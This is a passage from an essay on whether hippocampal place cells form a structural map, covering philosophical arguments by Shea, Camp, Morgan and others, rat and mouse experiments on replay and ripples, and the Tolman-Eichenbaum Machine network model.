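A cell's connections to other cells, rather than its correlation with a location, can determine what it represents. Shea imagines adding a cell, E, that fires jointly with its neighbours but does not itself respond to the rat's location. If E were linked strongly to B and C and weakly to the rest, it would represent somewhere between places 2 and 3. An unlabelled dot on a road map similarly represents a place through its distances from the labelled dots.

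Joint firing also correlates with nearness, so a sceptic could say that structure adds nothing to correlation. Shea replies with an example from vision. When both eyes look at an object, the difference between their angles indicates how far away it is. If one brain signal tracks the angle of the left eye and another the angle of the right, the difference between the signals correlates with the object's distance, and the brain can use it to guide a reach. This relation between two representations carries information about the object, not about how the eyes' directions are related. With place cells, the relation between A and B is about the relation between the places that A and B stand for. Contour lines on a walking map are similar in one respect. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* notes that their closeness already represents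 the gradient, so a mapmaker cannot also use it to mean something unrelated.

### Similarity as a cause

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski try to say more exactly what it means for the match to explain success. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed X and nothing else would change Y. X is how similar the map is to the maze, and Y is how well the rat finds food. They imagine putting a rat in a maze it knows and altering which of its place cells fire together, so that the map fits the maze less well. If the rat uses the similarity, its performance should fall roughly in proportion.

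An obvious objection is that the experimenter has changed only the brain. Why call the similarity a cause, when the pattern of firing would do? Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the pattern determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. Suppose the experimenter can also rearrange the maze to fit the altered map:

| | Original maze | Rearranged maze |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | Rat finds the food | Rat goes wrong |
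| Altered map | Rat goes wrong | Rat finds the food |

Neither the map nor the maze predicts success on its own. Whether they match predicts it in all four cases.

A rat with a damaged hippocampus might also go wrong, and its failure would not be evidence about similarity. An experimenter would therefore have to change which cells fire together while leaving each cell as active and as selective as before. If rearranging the maze then restored the rat's performance, that would be strong evidence that the first change had not simply damaged the hippocampus.

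Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect the rat's success to rise with the map's similarity to the maze only up to a point, because a map that included every detail would be slow to use, and one fitted too closely to past experience would predict the future badly. The fragmented, stretchable map that Jeffery describes is compatible with their account as long as the rat would do worse with a less accurate one.

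Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account differs from Shea's mainly in the role it gives to history. For Shea, past success helps to make an outcome count as the rat's task, whereas Gładziejewski and Miłkowski look at what the map contributes to the rat's present ability to navigate. If a rat with the brain of an experienced one were assembled by chance, it could probably have a map immediately on their account, but on Shea's it would have none until its behaviour had begun to succeed. The two accounts agree about ordinary rats, and both require that the rat actually use joint firing to find its way.

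### Would it be a map?

Even if the rat uses joint firing to navigate, it may not have a map. In *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, a review of Shea's book, Camp (2021) argues that a map represents many relations at once. Moving one town on a paper map automatically changes its distance from every other town. By contrast, someone can change one entry in a list of distances without updating the others, leaving the list inconsistent.

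Camp describes three ways a rat could plan a route with the same place cells. The last column gives Shea's response to each.

| | What the rat stores | How it plans | Shea's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | A list of pairs of cells, one for each step it has taken | It searches for pairs that link up and counts the steps | Not a structural representation |
| System 2 | Sequences of cells from earlier routes | It replays sequences, joins them where they share a cell and compares how long they take | A structural representation, but not a map |
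| System 3 | Links between cells that have fired together | Activity spreads through all the links until it reaches the goal, then dead ends go quiet | A structural representation and a map |

Suppose the rat has gone from place 1 to place 2, from 2 to 4, and from 3 to 4, and now wants to get from 1 to 4. All three systems will send it through place 2, but Systems 1 and 2 have to assemble the route piece by piece, so they can miss a possible combination or copy one incorrectly. System 3 avoids those mistakes, but it keeps no separate record of each route for the rat to consult later.

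Shea largely accepts this. In System 1, joint firing may have helped to create the list, but the rat plans by reading the list, whose entries are like sentences ("from 1 you can get to 2"), so joint firing represents nothing. System 2 uses joint firing in the way his theory requires, and each replayed chain relates a cell to several others. Only System 3 relates places across much of the rat's surroundings in a single representation.

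Shea admits that much of the replay data he relies on would fit System 1, so those data don't establish that the rat has a structural representation, let alone a map. Evidence that activity spreads across the whole array of place cells at once would favour System 3, but Camp says the findings on this were still tentative.

### Detectors and plants

Morgan and other critics count detectors, such as the cricket's cell, as structural representations. He argues that anything that meets the conditions for either also meets the conditions for the other, which would undo the distinction Ramsey's argument relied on. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends more as the room gets warmer, so the order of its shapes corresponds to the order of temperatures. If this makes the strip a structural representation, then being one doesn't distinguish the hippocampal map from a simple detector.

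Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by imagining a thermostat whose strip has a shape at 33 °C that is more like its shape at 17 °C than its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat would still work as long as 33 °C produced a distinct shape and that shape set the furnace correctly, so it doesn't depend on shapes being similar at neighbouring temperatures. In contrast, scrambling the distances between the towns on a road map would ruin it, even if every town kept its name.

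This test shows which uses of place cells depend on structure. The rat that presses a lever in the top right-hand corner needs only the cell for that corner. Scrambling the joint firing of the other cells would not affect its performance, so its place cells work as detectors in that task. But a rat that compares two routes before setting off would make mistakes if the firing were scrambled. The same cells can therefore count as detectors in one task and as parts of a structural representation in another.

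Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also contrast two people crossing a city. One has made the journey many times and turns left at the church because she sees it. The other is new to the city and follows satellite navigation, so her turns depend on the device's stored map as well as the streets. They think structural representations always involve some internal control of this kind. Replay would be an especially clear case, since the rat's hippocampus runs through a route while the rat is standing still.

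Morgan thinks structural representations look special because philosophers confuse them with the models we use in memory and imagination to think about things that aren't present. If the hippocampus is impressive because of replay, then this "offline" use may matter more than having the right structure. But structure matters too, because a rat that rehearsed its routes on a scrambled map would plan badly.

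He also argues that even plants have structural representations, so having them cannot be what makes a state mental. Shea doesn't see representations in simple systems as a problem. We can explain why a forest of dark trees has mostly dark moths by saying that birds ate the pale ones, but natural selection is still happening even if we don't mention it. In the same way, a simple creature might have representations even if we could explain its behaviour without them. I see no conflict here that bears on the rat, because Shea is giving conditions for content, not for having a mind, and his argument could succeed without showing that the rat thinks.

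### Does the concept do any work?

Artiga argues that defenders of structural representation face a dilemma. A broad definition includes detectors, but if extra conditions are added to exclude them, the explanation may come from those conditions. He considers four such conditions: the system must use the relations between its internal states, it must be sensitive to those relations, the structure must be rich, or the system must be able to use the structure offline. Different mechanisms satisfy different conditions, so he doubts that they form a single scientific kind.

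Camp's three systems give this worry some support. The label "structural representation" covers both System 2 and System 3, but knowing whether a rat searches a list or spreads activity across a network helps predict its errors. Facchin has argued for a similar conclusion, and *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* cites his claim that there are at least four distinct types of representation here. The paper compares sorting them to discovering that snakes, despite their looks, don't belong with the legless amphibians called caecilians.

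But Artiga argues against the claim that structural representations are a distinctive kind and an especially clear case of representation. He explicitly sets aside the use of structure to explain what a representation is about, which is how Shea uses it. Sensitivity to joint firing also can't explain the rat's success on its own, because a rat could be highly sensitive to joint firing and still get lost if the firing didn't match the maze. For place cells, the dilemma is a good reason to say which relation the rat uses and how, and not to rely much on the label "structural representation".

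### A match without content

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto accept that structural similarities between brain and world can help explain intelligent behaviour, but deny that this makes the similarities representations. They defend a radical form of enactivism, the view that basic cognition is skilled engagement with the world and has no content that could be accurate or inaccurate.

A door key shows why this objection is hard to dismiss. The key opens the door because its notches match the pins in the lock. If we file down a notch, the key stops working until we alter the lock to fit. The key passes the test in the table of maps and mazes, yet few people would say that it represents the lock, so success relevance alone is not enough for content.

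The best reply is that the rat, if Shea is right about it, calculates with its map, while a key calculates nothing about the lock. On his account, a representation is something that a system calculates with to perform a task. The rat combines the relation between places A and B with the relation between B and C to find routes, including routes it has never taken. Content also helps to explain particular mistakes. If joint firing wrongly links two places with a wall between them, we can predict that the rat will try to go through the wall from several different starting points, whenever the false link makes that route look shortest.

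Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could describe the same mistake as a mismatch that sends the rat into a wall, without using the word "wrongly". No recording of place cells would show that this description had missed something. Shea argues for content on the grounds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, in the rat as elsewhere in cognitive science. Someone who thinks content requires more, such as participation in a shared language, will not accept the conclusion even if all four premises are true.

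### Has anyone observed one?

Facchin's objection is more empirical. He argues that if structural representations are real parts of the brain, neuroscientists should be able to observe them, but reports of neural activity, from single cells to whole regions, have not revealed any.

Bechtel (2016) holds that research on place cells and grid cells explicitly aims to identify representations and to find out how the brain builds and uses them. On his reading, talk of representation is part of the explanation, not a gloss that neuroscientists add afterwards. This fairly describes what neuroscientists are trying to do, but their commitment to representations doesn't show that they have found any.

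A stronger reply is that recordings support only part of the claim. By recording place cells and replay, researchers have observed the candidate vehicle and, at least roughly, its correspondence to the surroundings. Recordings alone can't show that the rat uses it, because a pattern that guides the rat's decisions can look identical to one that merely accompanies them. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the pattern and see whether the rat chooses a different route.

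## Does the animal use the map to find its way?

Several kinds of experiment bear on whether the rat uses joint firing to find its way. They range from removing the whole hippocampus, which reveals the least about the map's structure, to switching on a handful of chosen place cells.

### Removing the hippocampus

In 1982, Richard Morris and colleagues tested rats in the water maze, a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. The rats started from different points around the edge, so no fixed series of turns would take them to the platform. Intact rats learned to swim almost straight to it. Rats without a hippocampus did much worse. They could still swim to a visible platform, so weakness, blindness or lack of motivation did not explain their difficulty.

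Hippocampal damage also makes detours harder. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes an experiment by Gordon Winocur and colleagues in which rats learned their way around an environment two weeks before surgery. When the experimenters later blocked the best route, intact rats readily switched to the next best one, while rats with hippocampal damage often went on making errors for many days. The damaged rats still moved purposefully towards the goal, and they did much better than damaged rats that had never seen the place before surgery. Other parts of the brain can evidently support some navigation. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes without a working hippocampus, as long as the goal stays in one place.

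Even a cleaner lesion result would do little to help Shea's argument, because a lesion removes the place cells, their joint firing and the hippocampus's other functions, including memory. If a rat had no map and had simply learned which way to swim whenever a given place cell fired, its place cells would be detectors, each paired with an instruction, and the rat would be just as lost without them.

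### How replay works

To plan a route, a rat probably has to activate the cells for places it has not reached yet. This happens during replay. Suppose the rat walks the length of the corridor in four seconds, so that cells A, B, C and D fire about a second apart. At the far end it stops to eat. Its hippocampus then produces a sharp-wave ripple, a short burst of electrical oscillation at 150 to 250 cycles per second. During the ripple, while the rat stays where it is, the four cells fire again in the same order or in reverse, all within about a tenth of a second.

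To find these sequences, researchers look for moments when the rat is still and many place cells fire at once. They cut each moment into short slices and estimate a position from each slice, using the same calculation that locates a moving rat from its place cells. If the positions trace a smooth path of reasonable length, the event counts as replay. To check that the path is not due to chance, researchers can shuffle which cell is which and see how often a path still appears.

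Replay can follow paths that the animal has never taken. *Replay and compositional computation* (Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues, 2022) describes rats that always ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turned left or right at the top. At rest, their replay crossed the whole top bar, joining two stretches that they had only run separately. In another experiment, rats could see part of a maze but not enter it. After the experimenters dropped food there, the rats' replay extended into that part, which they had never visited.

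### Paths to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from four rats in an open arena two metres square, with 36 wells in the floor. On each trial the rat first searched for liquid chocolate in a well it could not predict. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed from day to day. For the first 19 trials of each day, every search ended at a different well, so each trip home had a combination of start and finish that was new to the rat.

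Over two days per rat, Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and two metres. Sequences that occurred while the rat was away from home ended at the home much more often than anywhere else. They also lay closer to the path the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences were not just tracing whatever lay in front of the rats. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to match the path there instead.

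These findings would be hard to explain if replay only repeated earlier runs, but recordings cannot show that the sequences cause the rat's choices. The arena also had no obstacles, so the rat never had to plan a detour.

### Replay around moved barriers

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, added the obstacles. Their arena was 90 cm square and had nine wells. Before most sessions they put six barriers into a new selection of six of the twelve slots, which allowed 924 layouts. The rats could see and smell through the barriers but had learned not to climb over them. A rat might have been through more than 90 sessions in the same box. The researchers recorded from four rats, three of which had enough place cells for an analysis of replay.

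The replays bent around the barriers. Widloski and Foster scored how much the movements within each replay ran alongside nearby barriers instead of across them, then compared the score for the actual layout with the scores for the other 923 layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the actual layout scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the alternatives. The rats were also more likely to visit the home well after a replay that ended there.

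Only about 6 per cent of the candidate events met the criteria for replay, so Widloski and Foster also analysed all the candidates together. They measured the typical delay between activity for one spot and activity for another. The delay was longer when a barrier stood between the two spots, so it changed with the walking route even though the straight-line distance stayed the same. Delay is a relation between cells, which makes it close to the kind of vehicle Shea has in mind.

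Meanwhile, most of the place cells' fields stayed where they were. When Widloski and Foster compared each cell's firing across neighbouring sessions, 58 per cent of the comparisons met their test for stability. The pattern across all the cells at a given spot was stable in 87 per cent of comparisons. Many of the less stable cells seemed to respond to the barriers themselves, since their earlier firing tended to return when a barrier went back to its old slot. But the delays still reflected the layout when the researchers calculated them from the stable cells alone. The relations between cells can therefore change while the cells still represent the same places, which must be possible if the relations carry content of their own.

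A few replays went straight through a barrier. In a simulation, Widloski and Foster produced the same kind of error by leaving traces of an earlier layout in the connections between cells. On Shea's account, these replays would misrepresent two places as directly connected. It would be useful to know whether rats try to take a path through a barrier just after replaying it.

The experiment does not show that the relations guide the rat, because the experimenters moved the barriers rather than changing the replay directly. Whatever else the rat learned about the new layout changed at the same time as its replay.

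### Interrupting the ripples

In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) trained rats on a W-shaped track. From either outer arm the rat had to return to the centre, and from the centre it had to go to the outer arm it had not just visited. Whenever the equipment detected a ripple in a waking rat, it delivered a brief electrical pulse that cut the ripple short. Rats in a comparison group received pulses that missed the ripples.

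The rats with interrupted ripples made more mistakes when choosing an outer arm, which required them to remember where they had just been, but not when returning to the centre. Their place fields survived, so the interruption did not cause the mistakes by stopping the cells from firing in the right places. This is much better evidence than a lesion would give that something in the ripples matters.

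It is less clear what that something is, because a pulse stops all activity in the ripple, including both accurate and inaccurate sequences. The effect also depends on the task. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) interrupted waking ripples while rats repeatedly learned new locations, and found no effect on how well the rats memorised them.

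*Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that rats also performed worse on a maze when researchers suppressed their ripples during sleep after training. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a review that covers this experiment, calls the link between replay and retaining information "compelling, albeit incomplete". Because the rats were asleep and not about to choose a path, the result supports a role for ripples in storing memories, not in planning the next move.

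### Switching on chosen place cells

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) activated particular place cells in mice and watched what the animals did. The mice, with their heads held still, ran along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, they had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. Too many licks elsewhere ended the trial.

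Robinson and colleagues altered neurons in the hippocampus so that active cells glowed and a laser could make chosen cells fire. They identified cells that normally fired in the reward zone, then activated a group of them for one second as the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded, but the mice licked more at the stimulation point, as if they had already reached the reward. The effect, measured in 12 sessions with eight mice, tended to be larger when more of the targeted cells responded. Activating a larger number of cells that were not place cells did not increase licking.

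In another nine sessions with seven mice, the researchers activated cells that normally fired near the start of the track. The mice ran past the reward zone more often than in the sessions that targeted reward-zone cells. One explanation is that the mice took themselves to be back at the start and so expected the reward to be further on.

The experiment shows that activity in place cells can cause behaviour suited to the places where those cells normally fire. But a mouse could behave the same way if its place cells only detected individual places. It might have learned to lick when the reward-zone cells fired and to keep running when the start cells fired. The overshooting is a little harder to explain this way because it happened after the stimulation had stopped. However, the stimulation had lasting effects on other cells, and their activity might have kept the mouse running. Neither result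 requires the mouse to use the relation between the two groups of place cells.

### Reading a route from the links

A brain could use the relations by letting activity spread through the links between place cells, as in the third of Camp's three systems. For example, six places could lie in two rows, with 1, 2 and 3 along the top, 4, 5 and 6 directly below them, and food at place 3. Each place has one cell. Cells for neighboring places are linked because they fire together, but there are no diagonal links.

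Cell 3 starts with an activity of 1, and every other cell takes half the activity of the most active cell it is linked to. Cells 2 and 6 get 0.5, cells 1 and 5 get 0.25, and cell 4 gets 0.125. To find the food, the rat keeps moving to the neighbouring place with the most active cell until it arrives. From place 2, it goes straight to place 3.

Now suppose a wall goes up between places 2 and 3. The rat learns that it cannot pass, and the link between cells 2 and 3 disappears. Activity can now reach cell 2 only by way of cells 6 and 5:

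| Cell | Activity with the way open | Activity with the link gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 (food) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At place 2, the most active neighbour is now cell 5. At place 5 it is cell 6, and at place 6 it is cell 3, so the rat walks round the wall, even if it has never taken that route before. All six cells still fire in the same places, and only one link has changed.

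The example works only if the links reflect where the animal can go. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, older models set the strength of each link by the straight-line distance between the two cells' fields. Two cells with fields on either side of a thin wall would then keep a strong link, and activity would spread across the wall.

This mechanism has been modelled but not observed. Replay usually starts at the rat's position, so the sequences that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded resemble the second stage of the example, in which the rat's route follows the activity to the food. They are not evidence for the first stage, in which activity spreads out from the food. Other models produce similar sequences in different ways. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* combines a memory of the goal with a type of attractor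 network that may underlie grid cells, and generates new paths without storing any routes. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, simulated replay avoids barriers after the modellers supply information about each new layout. Researchers therefore cannot tell which calculation produced a replay from the fact that it bends round a wall.

### Planning or remembering?

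Replay may not be planning. In Pfeiffer and Foster's task, the home well was both where the rat had repeatedly found chocolate and where it was about to go, so a memory of past rewards could look like a plan. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a maze task to separate the two. The task encouraged replay just before the rat had to make a choice from memory. The places replayed did not reliably relate to the rat's next choice. They were more often places where the rat had been rewarded before or had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories and does not directly guide the next move.

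If the sequences do not predict the rat's choice, the rat is probably not choosing by comparing them, at least in this task. That is a serious problem for the version of Shea's account in which the rat compares several sequences and picks the shortest.

Some of Pfeiffer and Foster's results still fit planning better. Once the rat had returned home, replay did not favour the well where it had just found chocolate, even though that well was also a recent reward site. The sequences also tended to match the rat's path even when it was heading away from home. But their comparison between future and past paths is less persuasive than it looked. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that after a rat stops moving, its replays avoid the path it has just taken. If they do so for some simple reason, replay will match the future path better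 than the past one without any planning. This avoidance would not explain why so many sequences end at the home well.

Replay could also serve both planning and memory preservation, at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, studied people making choices. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less often recently. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, raises the possibility that some replay is merely a by-product of existing strong connections within groups of cells.

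Other hippocampal activity might choose the route if replay does not. While a rat is moving, its place cells fire in shorter sequences within each cycle of the theta rhythm, the oscillation that accompanies movement. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) reports that these sequences depend on where the rat is going. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) describes a signal that need not involve sequences. As rats crossed a honeycomb-shaped maze, the firing of each place cell depended on the rat's direction relative to a particular point. These points clustered near the goal and moved when the goal did, so a rat could follow such a signal without comparing routes.

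### Building the map in advance

Replay might also help a rat find its way later, even when it isn't used to plan the next move. Loren Frank, a senior researcher on the Gillespie study, suggested in an article by Lyon (2021) that replay may update a map that the animal uses in future. Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) worked out how this could happen in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*.

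Their model starts from cells that respond to the distance and direction of an object, a wall or a reward. Suppose a rat finds food in a familiar room. Replay then activates the cells for other places in sequence, moving outwards from the food. At each step, the model updates the direction and distance to the food, as path integration would if the rat were actually walking, and stores the result in the memory for that place. When replay reaches the place three steps south of the food, the model stores "food three steps north". The next time the rat arrives there, it can retrieve this memory and head north, even if it has never walked to the food from that side.

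In simulations, Bakermans and colleagues trained a network to choose directions from its location alone. It failed when the walls or rewards moved. A network that received the directions and distances to walls and rewards could find its way in new layouts without further training. The researchers also analysed two sets of rodent recordings. After replay that started from a newly discovered landmark, some place cells developed firing fields in the remote places the replay had reached. When the landmark moved, new fields appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position. Because these are recordings, something else could have caused both the replay and the new fields, but the match in distance and direction is a specific prediction that could easily have failed.

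If Bakermans and colleagues are right, Gillespie's results are much weaker evidence against a map, because replay would affect choices made long afterwards, when the rat reached a place that the replay had covered. But the map's structure would also be used at a different time from the one Shea describes. The relations between places would matter during replay, when the direction to food is worked out from one place to the next. A rat that later retrieves "food three steps north" can use that direction without a map. A false link between places during replay would therefore lead to wrong directions being stored throughout the room.

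### Has anyone changed the links?

Testing Shea's argument requires changing the relations between place cells without changing the activity of individual cells, and none of the main experiments does this.

| Experiment | What the experimenters changed | What happened to the relations between cells |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | They removed the hippocampus | They disappeared along with the cells |
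| Pfeiffer and Foster | They moved the goal | The study recorded sequences but did not alter them |
| Widloski and Foster | They moved the barriers | They changed as the rats learned |
| Jadhav and colleagues | They cut ripples short | Replay sequences broke off, accurate or not |
| Robinson and colleagues | They switched on chosen cells | They changed afterwards, when cells remapped |

The remapping in the last row was a side effect of the stimulation. Many place cells, including cells that the laser had not targeted, afterwards fired in different parts of the track. The further the fields shifted away from the reward zone, the less the mice licked there, although the shift accounted for only about an eighth of the variation. Because the fields and the relations changed together, we cannot tell from this result which of them the change in licking depended on.

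Experiments with CPP, a drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening connections between neurons, come closer to answering this question. *Time to put the mammillothalamic pathway into context* reports that place fields survived the drug, but the animals did not replay the routes they had run under its influence. The drug can therefore prevent replay of a sequence while leaving the cells' place fields intact. However, CPP acts throughout the brain, so if an animal then got lost, the missing sequences might not be the reason. The drug also prevents replay of a whole experience and cannot replace one link with another.

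There is good evidence that place cells help to guide behaviour, and suggestive evidence that replay does. There is no direct evidence that the rat uses joint firing to find its way. In the six-place example, the decisive experiment would be to weaken the link between cells 2 and 3 while leaving the path between their places open. If the rat navigates by the links, it should leave place 2 by way of 5 and 6, as if a wall stood between places 2 and 3. If the experimenters then built that wall, the same route should be the right one.

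## How does the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine learn a map?

Researchers can read or change every connection in an artificial network, which they can't do in a rat's brain. That makes it easier to work out how a map might form, and what grid cells and place cells would each contribute to it. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that learns how places are related separately from what is at each place, and binds the two in memory. The network is named after Tolman, for his work on maps, and Howard Eichenbaum, a neuroscientist who argued that the hippocampus stores relations among all kinds of things, including places.

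### Predicting the next object

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM) moves from place to place in a small simulated world. At each step it receives labels for the object in front of it and for its next move, and it has to predict the next object. Part of a walk might read "lamp, north, tree, east, shoe". The network never receives a plan of the world or its own coordinates, and it does not choose where to go. The researchers place objects from a set of 45 at random, so a tree gives no clue to what is beside it.

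The network can only guess what it will find on its first visit to a place, but it can do better when it returns. Suppose it starts at a cat and goes one step north, one east, one south and one west. These moves cancel out, so the network is back where it started and should predict the cat. A record of which object followed which would not help, because the network has never taken that last step west before. It needs the rule that these four moves cancel out, which holds in every room regardless of what the room contains.

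Families follow similar rules. "Parent" leads from Emily to Bob, "sibling" from Bob to Cat, and "niece or nephew" from Cat back to Emily. (TEM's family trees number the nieces and nephews, so the last step is not ambiguous.) The order of steps matters in a family but not on a floor. Going north and then east leads to the same spot as east and then north, but Emily's parent's sibling is her aunt, while her sibling's parent is her own parent.

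An agent that knows the rules of a world can explore much less. In Whittington and colleagues' example of a small world, a walk of 18 steps passes through every place. An agent that knows the rules can then infer all 42 links between the places, while one that doesn't would have to try every link.

### Where, what and both together

TEM uses three activation vectors. The first, g, is a structural code for where the network is, regardless of what is there. Whittington and colleagues compare its units to cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains grid cells. The second, x, is a sensory code for the current object, which they assign to the neighbouring lateral entorhinal cortex. The third, p, combines the other two and corresponds to the hippocampus in the model.

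Each move changes g:

new g = f(g + Wₐg)

Wₐ is the table of weights for action a, so "north" and "east" have different tables. The function f keeps every value between −1 and 1. This is path integration, except that the action can also be a non-spatial relation such as "uncle".

The network then multiplies every unit of g by every unit of x, an operation called the outer product:

pᵢⱼ = gᵢ × xⱼ

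A unit in p is therefore active only if the network is in the right part of the structure and sees the right object.

The memory is a further table of connections, M, among the units of p. TEM updates it at every step by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together:

new M = λM + η(p − p̂)(p + p̂)ᵀ

In this formula, p̂ is the pattern that the network predicted from g alone, λ is slightly less than 1 so that old memories fade, and η sets how fast new ones form. If the prediction was correct, p − p̂ is zero and the network stores nothing new.

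To recall what is at a place, the network feeds g into the units of p, with no object as input, and lets the activity circulate through M for up to five rounds. The connections restore the stored pattern from the part that g supplies, a process called pattern completion. A later version of TEM does this with a transformer's self-attention. Observing an object can also retrieve the places where the network has encountered it. This corrects errors that build up in g, much as an animal's contact with a wall corrects errors in its grid cells.

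The full model runs five of these circuits side by side, each averaging its sensory input over a different span of time. They share information only when storing and retrieving memories.

### One loop, step by step

A much smaller version shows how the parts work together. Four places form a square, with a cat at the bottom left, a dog at the top left, a tree at the top right and a book at the bottom right. The structural code has four units, for bottom, top, left and right. The network starts at the bottom left, so g = (1, 0, 1, 0). In this example, it has already learned suitable weights in other worlds.

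| Move | Change to g | New g | Object | Active units in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 0, 1, 0) | cat | bottom-cat, left-cat |
| North | (−1, +1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | dog | top-dog, left-dog |
| East | (0, 0, −1, +1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | tree | top-tree, right-tree |
| South | (+1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | book | bottom-book, right-book |
| West | (0, 0, +1, −1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | not yet seen | to be recalled |

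There are 16 units in p, one for each pairing of a structural unit with an object. At the start, bottom-cat and left-cat are active together, so Hebbian learning stores them as a pair. By the time the network reaches the book, M holds four pairs.

The move west brings g back to (1, 0, 1, 0). Feeding this into p switches on every unit with "bottom" or "left" in its name, two for each object. Each stored pair then receives activity equal to the number of its members that are on. The cat pair gets 2, because both are on. The dog pair gets 1, because left-dog is on but top-dog is not, and the book pair gets 1 for a similar reason. The tree pair gets 0. If a unit needs more than 1 to stay active, only the cat pair stays active, and the network predicts a cat before seeing one. When the cat appears, the prediction matches and M needs no correction.

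### How the weights come to fit

At the start of training, the weights are wrong. Suppose the move west left g unchanged at (1, 0, 0, 1). The same calculation would then wrongly recall the book. The training procedure, called backpropagation, traces such an error back through the recall, the stored memories and the earlier moves, and corrects the weights.

Therefore, g must be the same whenever the network returns to a place, whatever route it took, or the network will look up the wrong memory. It must also differ between places, or memories of them will interfere with each other.

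Of the two sets of weights, the tables Wₐ change slowly and carry over from one world to the next, while the memory M changes at every step. The researchers erase M whenever the network enters a new world, so anything the network keeps between worlds must be in the slow weights. The training floors also vary in size, from 61 to 127 places in one set of simulations, so the network cannot rely on a memorised floor plan.

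TEM typically needed 200 to 300 worlds, with a few thousand steps in most of them, to learn the rules of a flat floor. After that, it could predict an object correctly on its second visit to a place, even when it arrived from a new direction. Its accuracy in a new world rose with the share of places it had visited rather than the share of links it had tried, as expected if it had learned the rules.

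### What the trained units resemble

Whittington and colleagues first let the network wander at random over floors where each place had six neighbours. Many units in g came to fire in triangular lattices of several spacings, like grid cells. Others fired in parallel stripes, like the "band cells" that some researchers have reported in rats. In a new world, each lattice kept its spacing, and units that had fired next to each other still did. Units in p usually had compact firing fields, like place cells, and these fields moved when the objects changed. This gives a simple explanation of why place cells reorganise so much more than grid cells. A unit that fires only when a particular object is at a particular position in the structure has to fire somewhere else when that object moves.

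The triangles are less impressive than they look, because a floor where every place has six neighbours is itself a triangular lattice, unlike a rat's enclosure. On floors where each place had four neighbours, the units formed square lattices, and some formed squares on the six-neighbour floors as well. Whittington and colleagues cite a mathematical result that whether triangles or squares form depends on how training penalises activity in the grid units. The more robust finding is that repeating patterns of some kind appeared every time.

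Different habits of movement produced different units. When the network spent more time near the edges, some units in g fired along them, like the border cells found in rodents. When it tended to head for certain "shiny" objects, some units fired at a fixed distance and direction from any such object, as object-vector cells do in rodents. The corresponding units in p responded only to particular objects, like the "landmark cells" of the rodent hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues argue that an animal that often walks towards objects can predict its next move better if it keeps track of where they are.

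The network needed two changes to develop object-vector units. The researchers gave one of the five circuits a signal whenever the network was at a shiny object. They also withheld the actions from the part of the model that makes predictions, which encouraged that part to learn where the network was likely to go next.

### Orders, families and laps

TEM also learned structures that are not spatial. In one task, the places were positions in a ranking of four to six items, and the actions were steps such as "three higher". After training on many such rankings, the network could learn from a new one that A is above B, B is above C and so on down to E, then correctly infer that B is three above E. In another task, it learned family trees of 15 or 31 people. Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it could infer that Fran is Bob's niece.

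The researchers trained the network on one structure at a time, using many worlds that shared it. These results therefore show that the network can reuse a structure with new people or objects, but not that it can work out which of several structures a new world has.

The most direct comparison with an animal is with an experiment by Chen Sun and colleagues, in which mice ran round a track and received a reward only on every fourth lap. Some hippocampal cells fired at one spot on every lap, some at one spot on only one lap, and some at one spot but more strongly as the laps went by. TEM developed all three kinds in p when trained on a loop of eight places with a special event every fourth lap. Some of its g units distinguished the laps, but Sun and colleagues had not recorded from the entorhinal cortex, so nobody could check this against the mice.

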